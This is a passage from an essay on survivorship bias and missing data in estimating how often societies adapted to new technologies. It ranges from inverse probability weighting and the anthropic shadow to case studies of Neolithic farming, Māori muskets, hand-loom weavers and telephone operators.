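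A researcher who can estimate the recording probabilities can correct the bias by dividing each count by its probability. Here 54 / 0.9 gives 60 successes and 12 / 0.3 gives 40 failures, so the corrected success rate is 60 per cent. Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting.

The probabilities that successes and failures get recorded have to come from a source other than the record itself. For example, archaeologists might survey a valley and identify 50 settlements that existed when ironworking arrived, of which 30 lasted and 20 emptied within a century. If the surviving chronicles mention 27 of the 30 and 6 of the 20, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3. A researcher can then use them to correct the survival rate for neighbouring valleys where she has only chronicles, provided that chroniclers there had similar habits. The survey must also be independent of the chronicles, which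 is hard to ensure because archaeologists often decide where to dig by reading them. If they dug mainly at places the chronicles mention, the chronicles would look more complete than they are.

Without a survey of this kind, a researcher can only try several assumptions about how much more likely successes are than failures to enter the record. An observed success rate of 82 per cent implies a true rate of 75 per cent if successes are 1.5 times as likely to be recorded, 50 per cent if they are 4.5 times as likely, and 33 per cent if they are nine times as likely.

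The correction doesn't work when the record contains no failures, since zero divided by 0.3 is still zero. The researcher can still work out how many failures historians might have missed. Suppose she has 20 recorded successes, which implies about 22 real ones if each had a 90 per cent chance of being recorded. If each failure had a 30 per cent chance of being recorded, the chance that eight failures all went unrecorded is 0.7⁸, or nearly 6 per cent. That is above the usual 5 per cent cutoff, so the record is compatible with eight hidden failures, and the true success rate could be as low as 74 per cent. If each failure had only a 10 per cent chance of being recorded, the same reasoning allows 28 hidden failures and a true success rate as low as 44 per cent.

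### Filling in the blanks

Sometimes researchers know that a group existed but not how it fared. They must then decide how to treat the missing outcome, and a dispute over Seshat, a historical database, shows how much the results can depend on that choice.

Peter Turchin, Harvey Whitehouse and Pieter François founded Seshat, according to Keio University's 2019 announcement of the study that caused the dispute. Researchers use the database to code features of past societies, century by century. The team wanted to test the "Big Gods" hypothesis, that belief in gods who punish immorality drove the growth of large, complex societies. They drew on records of 414 societies in 30 regions over 10,000 years, according to LSE's *a fresh look at the origins of moralising religions*. In *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history* (Nature), Whitehouse, François and colleagues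 (2019) reported the opposite order, with such gods tending to appear only after a society had passed about a million people.

*Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods* (Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues, 2021) examined the computer code behind that result. Of the 801 observations in the statistical tests, 490 (61 per cent) were recorded as "unknown" or "suspected unknown" for moralising gods. The code changed all of these to "absent", and the original paper did not mention it. Only one of the twelve regions in the main test, the middle Yellow River valley, had a known absence of such gods in Seshat before their first known presence.

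Beheim and colleagues then tried three standard ways of handling the unknown cases: dropping them, filling them in by sampling from the known ones, and applying Laplace's principle of indifference, which treats the two possible answers as equally likely. Under all three, moralising gods became probable in much smaller and simpler societies. The model that dropped the unknown cases estimated that these gods emerged roughly 600 to 1,400 years before Seshat first records them. Moving each first appearance back by one century, the smallest unit in the data, was enough to reverse the order of gods and growth.

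The missing data were mostly for small societies without writing. Reconstructions from Polynesian ethnography suggest that Hawaiians believed in spirits who punished wrongdoing well before Europeans came, but the dataset first records these beliefs when Europeans arrived and wrote them down. Conquest also distorted the data, because Whitehouse's team gave conquered regions the characteristics of their conquerors. The recorded populations of the Deccan, Sogdiana and the Kachi Plain therefore rise from a few thousand to around 20 million within a century. Anyone using such data to judge adaptation region by region would count a people's defeat as a great success.

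Whitehouse and his co-authors retracted the paper in July 2021. In the notice, which Retraction Watch (2021) reprints, they accept that they should have coded some early periods as "absent" or "inferred absent" from the start instead of converting the blanks during the analysis. They maintain that their refined data still strongly support the original conclusion. In 2022 they published a corrected version, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, in another journal. They report there that handling the missing data properly does not significantly change the main findings.

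So the retraction did not settle which came first. The critics had their own stake in the question, since one of the fifteen, Ara Norenzayan, wrote the book *Big Gods*, and six of them declared that they work on another historical database. Beheim told Retraction Watch that he objected less to the conclusion than to the team's failure to say how much data was missing. Researchers still disagree about when silence in the sources counts as evidence of absence. Beheim and colleagues point to earlier work that inferred absence only where a detailed account of a society's beliefs did not mention such gods. A similar rule would suit studies of adaptation, where a researcher could infer that a group escaped serious harm only if someone had described its life in enough detail that they would have mentioned the harm.

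The treatment of missing outcomes matters just as much for the 100 invented groups. Suppose a researcher knows that all 100 existed but has outcomes for only 66. Dropping the other 34 gives an adaptation rate of 82 per cent, and filling them in from the known cases gives the same rate on average. Assuming each had an even chance of having adapted gives 71 per cent. Scoring them all as failures gives 54 per cent, and scoring them all as successes gives 88. The true rate is 60 per cent, and all five treatments miss it because they ignore that the outcomes themselves affected which groups left records. Without further assumptions, the researcher can say only that the rate lies between 54 and 88 per cent.

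### When the group is the whole species

Historians can find traces of a society that collapsed, but there could never be a historical record of human extinction, because nobody would be left to write it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes past frequencies a poor guide to catastrophes that could have killed everyone. They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the range of events that we could not have lived to observe.

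Their simplest model uses a volcanic eruption on the scale of Toba, which erupted in Sumatra 74,000 years ago and may have cut humanity to about a thousand people. P is the chance of such an eruption in a given period, and Q is the chance that humans survive one. Given that humans are here to ask, the probability that an eruption happened is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

The same survivorship formula applies here. Histories without an eruption always produce observers, and histories with one do so with probability Q. If the true chance of an eruption, P, is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, the chance estimated from surviving histories is 0.05 / 0.55, or one in eleven, so the true chance is 5.5 times as high as it looks. As Q approaches zero, this factor grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence" in historical estimates for events that would certainly extinguish humanity.

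The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that particle accelerators are safe because the Earth has survived 4.5 billion years of cosmic rays with far higher energies. Ćirković and colleagues reply that we would find ourselves on a surviving Earth however great the danger had been. They think this bias is weaker when the evidence comes from elsewhere, as when astronomers estimate the rate of supernovae by looking at other galaxies.

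Thomas accepts that one in eleven is the frequency to expect if we already know that the chance of an eruption is one half and that we survived. But he thinks a risk analyst needs to do the reverse, which is to estimate the chance from the frequency. To put numbers to his argument, suppose that humans have lived through eleven periods with one eruption, and that Q is 0.1. The analyst is comparing two hypotheses, that the chance per period is one half and that it is one in eleven.

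| What the analyst observes | Probability if the chance is 1/2 | Probability if it is 1/11 | Which it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans survive all eleven periods | 0.14% | 39% | 1/11, by about 280 to 1 |
| Exactly one eruption, given survival | 39% | 10% | 1/2, by about 4 to 1 |
| Both | 0.05% | 3.9% | 1/11, by about 72 to 1 |

The middle row shows the anthropic shadow. Thomas thinks the argument for the shadow relies on that row and leaves out the one above it. The evidence as a whole favours the frequency the analyst observed, as it would for coin tosses.

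A defender of the anthropic shadow could object that our survival can't be evidence, since we could not have observed anything else. Thomas answers with the example of Jill, a Martian who studies the Earth from a planet with no risk of extinction. Jill could have seen humanity die out, so she can clearly treat its survival as evidence that eruptions are rare or mild. Jack, on Earth, knows everything about eruptions that she does. The only difference is that he is Jack and she is Jill, and neither possibility is more likely under one eruption rate than another. So Jack should reach the same estimate.

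The argument is persuasive, but it depends on a contested question about what people can infer from their own place among all observers. Toby Crisford's *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022) had already argued that the shadow appears only if we also assume that there are very many inhabited planets and choose a very specific reference class, meaning the set of observers of which we consider ourselves random members.

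Philip Trammell and Lukas Finnveden worked through both assumptions in the comments on Rose (2024), a forum post titled *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that linked to Thomas's paper. In Trammell's example, the yearly risk of extinction is equally likely to be one half or one tenth. After one year of survival, the probability of the higher risk drops from 50 to about 36 per cent, as ordinary probability theory requires. Finnveden added a second planet and an observer who reasons as if she were drawn at random from everyone who ever lives. Her probability drops only to 38.5 per cent, so a small shadow remains. Trammell attributed the gap to a separate puzzle, the doomsday argument, in which our early place in history is evidence that history will be short. A large shadow would require her to reason as if she were drawn only from observers at the same stage of their civilisation's history,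 and neither Trammell nor Finnveden knew of anyone who had defended that choice.

If Thomas is right, humanity's survival through farming, steam and electricity is legitimate evidence that such transitions seldom cause extinction, but it is weak evidence because there have been so few. Suppose we generously treat the 23 past entries on Lipsey and his co-authors' list as separate trials, each with the same chance of ending the species. If that chance were 12 per cent, humanity would still survive all 23 about one time in twenty.

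Natural hazards have a much longer record. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall estimated the risk of extinction from such hazards using the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed. Thomas uses their estimate and rejects their worry that observer selection might undermine it. On those figures, the evidence favors a yearly extinction risk of one in 100 million over a risk of about one in 14,000 by a factor of a million. But nearly all of those years passed before anyone had domesticated a plant, so the estimate is evidence about asteroids and volcanoes and very little evidence about new technology.

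## Which collapses and failed adoptions belong in the class?

A technology transition that ruined one people but spared the rest of humanity can leave traces, so someone compiling cases can look for such failures. But states have been collapsing for five thousand years, and some technology was nearly always spreading at the time, so anyone who links the two freely can make the record look as bleak as they want.

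A candidate should therefore meet three conditions.

1. The group took up the technology, or others brought it in and the group had to live with it.
2. The group lost badly, meaning that a large share of its members died or lost their freedom, land or living.
3. There is good evidence that the technology contributed to the loss.

The third condition matters most because coincidences are common. *A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience* puts the median lifetime of premodern societies at around 200 years. If the risk were the same every year, a society's chance of ending within t years would be 1 − 2^(−t/200), or 29 per cent for a century. Of ten societies that adopted iron, about three would be gone a hundred years later even if iron had made no difference to them. Signs of how the technology did the damage, and comparisons with groups it reached later, are therefore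 much stronger evidence than timing.

The third condition requires only that the technology contributed to the failure, because few disasters have a single cause. People who compile lists of transitions rarely apply even this weak test to successes. Britain was far richer in 1900 than in 1800, and they count it as a success for steam without having to prove that steam was responsible. If only the failures have to meet the third condition, the estimated base rate of adaptation will be too high.

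### Farming in Europe

Farming reached the Aegean about 8,500 years ago, central Europe about 7,500 years ago, and Britain and Ireland about 6,000 years ago. In *Regional population collapse followed initial agriculture booms in mid-Holocene Europe*, Shennan, Downey and colleagues (2013) used radiocarbon dates to estimate how populations changed afterwards. A region with many datable bones, hearths and grains from a particular century probably had a lot of people at the time. The researchers added up 7,944 dates from 12 regions, correcting for sites that archaeologists had dated many times, and compared each region's curve with 50,000 simulated curves for a steadily growing population.

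In 10 of the 12 regions, the population grew unusually fast after farming arrived and then fell back. The first boom lasted about 250 years in Ireland, 450 in Scotland and roughly a thousand in the Paris Basin and the Rhône valley. Most regions seem at times to have lost about as large a share of their people as the Black Death killed, which historians estimate at 30 to 60 per cent.

Whether these farmers "lost badly" depends on the comparison. In most regions the population fell back to a long-term trend that was itself rising, so there were probably still more people than before farming. Only in Scotland and Ireland did it drop significantly below the trend. Some of the missing people may simply have moved. (The farmers' health and the inequality among them are separate questions.)

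Other researchers doubt that the falls were so steep. Some statisticians reject summing radiocarbon dates because it can create peaks and troughs that have nothing to do with population. *Tracing long-term demographic changes* estimates population differently and finds no steep decline in central Europe or southern Scandinavia. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* compares the radiocarbon record with cemeteries, where a high share of young skeletons points to a high birth rate. That share begins to dip about 1,200 years after farming arrived, but the dip is not statistically significant, while the dip in the radiocarbon dates is.

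If the busts were real, their cause is still unsettled. Shennan and colleagues found almost no relationship between the busts and climate, and speculated that farmers had outgrown their land, exhausted the soil or relied on too few species. *Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with solar activity and climate stability* reaches the opposite conclusion about climate.

Kondor, Bennett and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe*, used a simulation to investigate what caused the busts. They divided Europe into more than 33,000 hexagons, each with room for one village of about 150 people, and let the villages grow, split and spread. When climate was the only disturbance, the population fluctuated slightly over a couple of centuries, even when they doubled the effect of climate on harvests. The real swings took about 500 years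 from peak to trough. The simulation produced swings of about the right length and size once crowded villages could attack each other and the winners could go on attacking. Since farming made the crowding possible, it would be an indirect cause of the busts. But Kondor and colleagues built the link between crowding and violence into the model, so their result is evidence only that conflict could have caused the busts.

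The best evidence of people actually disappearing comes from a tomb at Bury, 50 kilometres north of Paris. In *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin*, Seersholm, Ramsøe and colleagues (2026) analysed 132 genomes from the tomb. One community buried its dead there until about 3000 BC. After a gap, a second community with mostly southern French and Iberian ancestry used the same tomb. The researchers found no relatives across the two groups, and pollen from the region indicates that forest grew back during the gap. The first group's dead include more young people than normal mortality would produce.

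So newcomers largely replaced these farmers, but their fate is hard to link to farming, which had reached the Paris Basin about 2,200 years earlier. Plague is one possible cause. Seersholm and colleagues found it in only 4 per cent of the first group's samples, though *Repeated plague infections across six generations of Neolithic Farmers* reports it in at least 17 per cent of 108 people from Scandinavia. Some researchers argue that living among livestock in dense settlements exposed farmers to new diseases, but *Lethal plague outbreaks in Lake Baikal hunter-gatherers 5,500 years ago* reports plague in 18 of 46 people who didn't farm.

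Britain may offer a rarer case, a society that took up a technology and then dropped it. Stevens and Fuller (2012), in *Did Neolithic farming fail?*, argue that people there began growing cereals in about 4000 BC but lived mainly from herding between 3300 and 1500 BC. The population declined during this shift, which Stevens and Fuller attribute to a change in climate. Bishop, in *Did Late Neolithic farming fail or flourish?*, uses Scottish plant remains to question whether the pattern holds across the British Isles. Even if it does, people who switched from wheat to cattle when the climate changed may have been adapting rather well.

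### Salt in southern Mesopotamia

In 1958 Thorkild Jacobsen and Robert Adams, in *Salt and Silt in Ancient Mesopotamian Agriculture*, proposed that irrigation had slowly ruined the soil of Sumer, in what is now southern Iraq. River water contains a little salt, and on flat, hot land much of the water evaporates and leaves the salt behind. Irrigation also raises the water table, and once it is close to the surface, the soil draws salty groundwater up towards the roots.

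Jacobsen and Adams drew their evidence of salt damage to Sumerian fields largely from cuneiform accounts. In these accounts barley, which tolerates salt better than wheat, displaced wheat over the centuries. Yields also fell. Fields at Girsu produced about 2,537 litres of grain per hectare around 2400 BC and 1,460 by 2100 BC. At Larsa in about 1700 BC the figure was 897, 65 per cent less than the first Girsu figure, though part of the gap may reflect differences in land between the two cities. Jacobsen and Adams thought that salt had played an important part in the break-up of Sumerian civilisation but was not the only cause.

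*Salt, Seed, and Yields in Sumerian Agriculture* (Powell, 1985) rejects the theory, arguing that the texts do not document a steady build-up of salt and that Sumerian farmers knew how to wash it out of their fields. *A defense of the theory of progressive soil salinization* (Artzy and Hillel, 1988) replies that the process was practically uncontrollable on poorly drained land in a dry river valley. This reply concerns how soils behave rather than what the scribes recorded, and both papers could be right if salt ruined some districts while farmers in others coped.

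The second condition is easier to meet, at least at the end of the period. Written records from Ur, Larsa and other southern cities peter out within a few decades of about 1740 BC. But around then Hammurabi's son Samsuiluna also crushed a revolt in the south, and changes in the river channels may have left the cities short of water. People had by then irrigated these fields for over three thousand years, so classing Mesopotamian irrigation as a failure requires a reason not to count that long use as a success.

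### Muskets in New Zealand

Historians know far more about the Musket Wars, which Māori tribes fought against one another mostly between 1818 and 1840. The first guns had little effect. In 1807 a war party of about 500 Ngāpuhi, a northern tribe, marched south with a handful of muskets, and its enemies ambushed it during a meal at Moremonui. According to RNZ's *The Musket Wars*, the party never got to use its muskets. In 1821 the Ngāpuhi leader Hongi Hika returned from a voyage to England and Sydney with several hundred muskets and attacked tribes that had few or none. The other tribes had to arm themselves or risk destruction. Keane's *Musket wars* describes an arms race in which tribes raised more pigs and grew more potatoes to pay European traders for guns.

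Te Ara, the New Zealand government's online encyclopedia, estimates that the Musket Wars caused around 20,000 deaths, directly or indirectly, but warns that nobody knows the true number. *Musket Wars Page 2* (2021), a copy of an overview by the government website NZHistory, puts the population at perhaps 100,000, which would mean that one person in five died. (New Zealand lost 18,000 people in the First World War, from a population of more than a million.) The victors enslaved many others or drove them from their land.

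Historians dispute how much of this to blame on muskets. According to NZHistory's summary, Angela Ballara argues in *Taua* that tribes fought over custom and old grievances and would have done so anyway, and that muskets only made the fighting more destructive. Even on her account, the case meets the third condition, which concerns the size of the loss and not the reason for the fighting.

Ballara and James Belich also hold that potatoes contributed more to the bloodshed than muskets did. Only men could grow kūmara, the traditional sweet potato, because of the rituals involved, so they had to stay home for part of the year. Women and slaves could grow potatoes, which freed men to fight for longer. Potatoes also yielded more food per hectare, and war parties could carry the surplus or trade it for guns. If Ballara and Belich are right, the case still belongs in the class, but it is as much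 about a new crop as a new weapon. According to Te Ara, disease did more harm to Māori in the decades that followed, so a compiler who checked the population only in 1890 would blame muskets for deaths that influenza and measles had caused.

The Moriori of the Chatham Islands suffered the worst loss, though they had taken no part in the arms race. They had renounced killing centuries earlier. In 1835 about 900 members of two Māori tribes, whom the wars had pushed out of their homeland, sailed to the islands with muskets. The invaders killed about 300 Moriori and enslaved the rest. Killing, enslavement and disease reduced the Moriori population from about 1,700 to about 100 by 1862.

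### Guns and captives in West Africa

Radburn (2021) notes in *The British gunpowder industry and Atlantic slavery, c.1701-1807* that firearms have been the most controversial of the many goods British traders exchanged for captives, and that millions of guns went to Atlantic Africa in the eighteenth century. Some historians believe there was a cycle in which African states used imported guns to take captives, then sold the captives for more guns. Sceptics reply that many of the guns were shoddy, that farmers used them to protect crops, and that African wars had other causes.

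Whatley (2018), in *The gun-slave hypothesis and the 18th century British slave trade*, tested the gun-slave cycle with annual figures for slave voyages and for British trade with Africa. Gunpowder is a useful measure because people use it up. He found that gunpowder imports and slave exports were cointegrated, meaning that each could wander over time but the gap between them tended to close. When gunpowder imports rose above their usual level relative to slave exports, more slave exports followed. Other goods, such as cloth, might show the same pattern because trade in all goods rose in busy years, so Whatley ran 17 placebo tests with harmless goods in place of gunpowder, and the result held up.

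This is strong evidence that guns increased the trade, though it covers only British merchants and doesn't show who did the raiding or how large the trade would have been without guns. Europeans had been buying captives on the African coast for about two centuries before they sold firearms there in great numbers. Still, ships carried off about 6.5 million Africans in the eighteenth century, so guns would have been catastrophic even if they caused only a modest share of the trade. The communities that raiders attacked lost, while kings who bought guns, such as those of Dahomey and Asante, often gained.

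### Iron and the end of the Bronze Age

A useful test also has to reject some cases, and the Late Bronze Age collapse is a good check of whether it does. Around 1200 BC the Hittite empire in Anatolia fell, the palaces of Mycenaean Greece burned, and attackers sacked the trading city of Ugarit on the Syrian coast. Egypt survived but lost its possessions in the Levant. Lipsey and his co-authors date iron to 1200 BC. Someone using only their list of technologies and a timeline of fallen states would conclude that iron was a disaster for the eastern Mediterranean.

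The attackers of 1200 BC evidently fought with bronze, so iron weapons are unlikely to explain the collapse. An earlier theory proposed that cheap iron weapons let ordinary fighters overthrow palaces that had controlled the supply of bronze, since iron ore is common and bronze needs tin from far away. But *From Bronze to Iron* (1978), Jane Waldbaum's count of the region's surviving metalwork, found that only about 3 per cent of weapons from the twelfth century BC were iron. The share was about 20 per cent in the eleventh century and passed half only in the tenth. If the collapse and the spread of iron are connected, the collapse may have led smiths to turn to iron by disrupting the tin trade.

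Most historians now blame some combination of drought, earthquakes, invasion, revolt and the failure of trade. Iron meets the first condition and arguably the second, but not the third.

### What falls when a state falls

The Bronze Age palaces raise a further problem with condition 2, because a palace could end without ruining the people who supported it. The standard account, anthropologist Joseph Tainter's *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), says a society has collapsed when it rapidly and significantly loses an established level of social and political complexity. It ends up with fewer ranks and specialists, less central control and less trade. Tainter argues that societies solve problems by adding officials, armies and rules, and that each addition uses more resources and achieves less than the one before. Eventually the arrangement takes more from the people who support it than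 it gives back, and its collapse may leave them better off.

Some critics think even this definition encourages people to see endings where there were none. In *Questioning Collapse* (2009), edited by Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee, archaeologists emphasise how much of a society can outlast its government. Maya rulers in the southern lowlands lost their cities in the eighth to tenth centuries, yet millions of people speak Mayan languages today. Jared Diamond's *Collapse* (2005), which the book criticises, has a broader definition that also covers a drastic fall in population. The European busts could be collapses under Diamond's definition even though there was no state to fall, but under Tainter's they would count only if the farmers' society also became much simpler.

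Neither definition is enough by itself for judging adaptation. Subjects of a fallen state may escape taxes, conscription and forced labour, or they may lose the irrigation and protection that kept them alive, so a compiler has to find out which happened. It would also be a mistake to assume that people did well because their state prospered, since a state can prosper while many of its people suffer terribly, as in the slave states of the American South.

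Large datasets of states make this problem worse. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer and colleagues (2023) applied survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, to 324 premodern states from five millennia. The risk that a state would end rose steeply during its first two centuries and then levelled off. Droughts and invasions matter, but Tim Kohler, an archaeologist on the team, says in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) that they are often just triggers, whose effect depends on a society's internal condition. The team suggests environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and extractive institutions as possible reasons why states lose resilience, but has not tested which is right.

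This analysis doesn't measure technology. Someone could add the date at which iron or gunpowder reached each state and see whether the risk of ending then rose faster than expected from the state's age. But that would still be a study of governments, which can end when a neighbour annexes the state as well as when the state falls apart. Annexation may be more common. In *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, a simulation of the Old World, about 30 per cent of states collapsed from within and rivals annexed the rest. The dataset would also miss most of the failures in this section, because the early European farmers, the Māori tribes, the Moriori and many of the raided African communities had no state.

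Luke Kemp, another member of Scheffer's team, gives technology a larger role in *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a history of collapse that draws on more than 400 societies. He argues that rulers could dominate people where there was grain to seize, where a few could monopolise weapons such as bronze swords, and where geography made it hard to leave. Inequality and rivalry among elites then weakened these societies until a shock brought them down. He also thinks that collapse often left ordinary people better off. On this account, bronze contributed to collapse by helping to create an unequal state, perhaps centuries earlier. This is plausible, but the link between weapons and collapse is too indirect to be much help in deciding whether any particular transition failed.

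### Which cases pass

| Technology and group | Taken up or imposed? | Lost badly? | Did the technology contribute? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming, early farmers of western Europe | Taken up | Compared with the peak, yes; compared with the time before farming, probably not in most regions | Perhaps, through crowding and conflict | Doubtful |
| Cereals, Britain after 4000 BC | Taken up, then perhaps dropped | Population declined | Climate is the main suspect | Doubtful |
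| Irrigation, southern Mesopotamia | Taken up | Yes, by about 1700 BC | Disputed | Doubtful |
| Muskets, Māori tribes | Taken up | Yes, about one in five died | Yes, together with the potato | Passes |
| Muskets, Moriori | Imposed | Yes, over nine in ten | Yes, together with disease | Passes |
| Guns, raided communities in West Africa | Imposed | Yes | Yes, to an unknown extent | Passes |
| Iron, eastern Mediterranean states | Taken up | The palaces did; their subjects are less certain | No, it spread too late | Fails |

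All three cases that pass involve guns, but neither muskets nor gunpowder is among the 24 technologies on Lipsey and his co-authors' list. A compiler who keeps strictly to that list finds no clear failure in this search. Irrigation isn't on the list either, though she could count it as part of the domestication of plants.

She could include muskets in the same way, as something that iron made possible, but then she would have to include everything else made of iron. Alternatively, she could change the rule, as she would for the cotton gin, to admit narrow technologies. She would then have to search as hard for narrow technologies that turned out well, such as smallpox vaccination, as for those that did harm. Suppose, hypothetically, that 15 of 20 groups adapted to general-purpose technologies, a rate of 75 per cent. Adding five disasters with guns lowers the rate to 60 per cent. But if a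 proper search under the new rule would have found 15 successes along with those five disasters, the rate among all 40 cases would still be 75 per cent. The apparent drop would come entirely from having looked only for disasters.

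## Whose fate is judged: a nation, a class or the species?

The list of 24 technologies already includes one that can be counted as a clear failure, the three-masted sailing ship. Sailing ships carried the muskets that ruined so many Māori, Moriori and West Africans. Whether the ship counts as a success depends on the unit of analysis, meaning the kind of group whose fate is judged, such as a nation, a social class, an occupation or the whole human species.

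### One ship, several fates

The case for success comes from Europe's Atlantic coast. *The Rise of Europe* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2005) compares Britain, France, the Netherlands, Portugal and Spain with the rest of western Europe. Average income in these five Atlantic traders rose by about 80 per cent between 1500 and 1820, against about 30 per cent elsewhere, though the figures for 1500 are rough reconstructions. The profits of ocean trade were too small to explain the gap directly. Acemoglu and his co-authors argue that the trade enriched merchants, who could then press for secure property rights where the monarchy was weak enough to give way, as in Britain and the Netherlands.

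Even in Europe the gains were uneven. Leonor Freire Costa, Nuno Palma and Jaime Reis (2015), in *The Great Escape?*, estimate that at the height of Portugal's empire, the country's income per head would have been at least a fifth lower without it, but Portugal still fell behind its northern rivals. Bekar and colleagues write that the sea route to Asia undermined the trading system that Venice had built over centuries.

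The ship brought catastrophe to the Americas. *Earth System Impacts of the European Arrival and Great Dying in the Americas After 1492* (Koch, Brierley and colleagues, 2019) combines 119 published regional population estimates. It estimates that about 60 million people lived there in 1492, with a middle range of 45 to 78 million, and that the population had fallen by about 90 per cent, or roughly 55 million people, by 1600.

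Other scholars have put the starting population as low as 8.4 million (Alfred Kroeber in 1939) and as high as 112 million (Henry Dobyns in 1966). The estimates differ so much because nobody counted before the epidemics came, and some scholars worked backwards from colonial records by assuming a death rate. The choice of estimate hardly changes the verdict, because if 6 million people were left in 1600, as Koch and his co-authors' figures imply, even Kroeber's starting point gives a loss of nearly 30 per cent. Disease, which came by ship with the conquerors, did most of the killing, and war, forced labour and hunger made it worse.

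Slave traders used the ship itself to hold and transport enslaved Africans. The SlaveVoyages database, which historians compiled from shipping records, estimates that about 12.5 million people left Africa on slave ships between 1501 and 1866, of whom about 10.7 million arrived and 1.8 million died at sea. Nobody has a reliable figure for those who died in the raids or on the march to the coast.

The five Atlantic states had about 28 million inhabitants in 1500, on Angus Maddison's estimates. If Koch and his co-authors are right, the Americas had twice as many, so these terrible losses did not fall on a minority during a transition that benefited most people.

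The result changes again when the whole species is judged, because by total population the ship was a great success. World population was larger in 1700 than in 1500, despite the population collapse in the Americas. Ships also carried American crops to the rest of the world, and Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian (2011), in *The Potato's Contribution to Population and Urbanization*, attribute about a quarter of the Old World's population growth between 1700 and 1900 to the potato.

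### Hand-loom weavers

Groups inside a single country can have opposite fates too. Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, estimates that Britain had 37,000 hand-loom cotton weavers in 1780. Machines then made yarn cheap and plentiful, which created more work for weavers, and by 1820 there were 240,000. Power looms wove about 10 per cent of British cotton cloth in that year and 95 per cent in 1845. By 1860 only about 10,000 hand-loom weavers were left.

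Their pay rose and fell as well. Around 1770 a weaver earned about 70 per cent of a building labourer's wage. Between 1793 and 1817, the "golden age" of the trade, weavers earned on average about 1.35 times a building labourer's pay, 93 per cent more than the old ratio would have given them. (In his conclusion, Allen says they earned double or triple a labourer's pay, which must refer to the best years or to farm labourers.) Wages collapsed in the 1820s. By mid-century a building labourer earned three to four times as much as a hand-loom weaver, who was close to bare subsistence.

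Allen thinks the high wages of the golden age helped to end it. A good weaver averaged about 65 passes of the shuttle a minute. William Horrocks's power loom of 1802 managed only 35, but it could still compete because weavers had become so expensive, and because factories ran longer hours and employed women, who earned less. Allen calculates that at weavers' old relative pay, the loom would have needed about 70 passes a minute, a speed engineers did not reach until about 1820. His comparison with Ulster supports the argument. Linen weavers there kept working by hand through the 1840s because Irish labour was cheap, and power looms spread only after the Famine had reduced the number of workers and raised wages.

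The trade never recovered. The weavers' own fate is less clear, because Allen follows the occupation rather than individual people. Older men may have stayed in it until they died while their sons found other work. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, recalls Friedrich Engels's account of weavers in Manchester working 18 hours a day for collapsing wages, with little other work open to them. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024) uses the same weavers as its example of what a long view of rising living standards leaves out, and notes that the power looms employed fewer workers.

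### Hand spinners

The machines that made the weavers prosperous took work from a larger group, the women and children across Britain who spun yarn at home. Allen writes that by 1770 the wool industry alone employed most of the country's women. Benjamin Schneider (2023), in *Technological Unemployment in the British Industrial Revolution*, estimates that spinning employed up to 8 per cent of the population, which would be over half a million people and probably no more than a third of adult women. The estimates may differ because Allen and Schneider treat part-time work differently.

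Historians also disagree about how much income the spinners had to lose. Allen argues that their wages had risen so much by the eighteenth century that even crude machines were worth inventing. Humphries and Schneider (2019), in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, collected records of what spinners produced and earned from the late sixteenth to the early nineteenth century. They found that pay was low and rose little before the machines arrived. If they are right, each spinner lost a small income, but many of their households were poor.

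Both sides agree that the work disappeared. Schneider finds unemployment among spinners in some places from the 1780s and as late as the 1830s. Allen calls it the first large-scale technological unemployment and blames it for much of the poverty among farm labourers, who now had to support a family on one wage. In the 1820s the journalist William Cobbett visited a Cotswold village that had once spun wool for the Witney blanket makers and found its women and girls without work. Many younger women in Lancashire could go into the mills, but women in the southern farming counties mostly couldn't, so whether a later generation recovered depended on where it lived.

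The household is another possible unit. Around 1790, a Lancashire family in which the husband wove and the wife spun lost her income, but his doubled. A farm labourer's family lost the wife's earnings and gained only somewhat cheaper clothes.

### Telephone operators

Telephone operators provide the best evidence on what happens to individual people. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied the American women who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. The telephone industry employed about 135,000 of them in 1920. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced most local operators with automatic exchanges in more than half of its network, one city at a time. Each changeover took minutes, and afterwards the city had 50 to 80 per cent fewer young women working as operators.

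Because cities automated at different times, Feigenbaum and Gross could compare operators whose city had automated with operators elsewhere, and both groups with similar working women in their own neighbourhoods. Finding the same women in the census ten years later was hard because most women changed their surname at marriage. They traced about 27,000 operators using family trees that descendants had posted on a genealogy website. To adjust for those they couldn't trace, they used inverse probability weighting, which gave more weight to the kinds of women who were harder to trace.

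Ten years after their city automated, telephone operators were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators than they would otherwise have been, a fall of about a third. Those over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working. Those who still had jobs were in occupations that paid about 5 per cent less, and they were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying one. A government survey of 78 displaced operators found that a year later 18 were back with the telephone company and 33 had work elsewhere. The other 27, about a third, were in neither group.

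Young women who entered the labour market later did better. Among white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, automation cut the share working as telephone operators by 0.66 percentage points, but the share with a job did not fall, and more of them became secretaries and waitresses. Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that employers found new uses for the available workers, and they find little sign that wages fell or that these women displaced other workers.

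The estimate for later cohorts is not very precise. Its margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.8 points to a rise of about 0.9, so at the usual standard of proof the data can't rule out the possibility that none of the lost jobs came back. Women under 21 also ended up in occupations that paid nearly 2 per cent less, and the recovery was weaker in factory towns and during the Great Depression.

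### Indian textile producers

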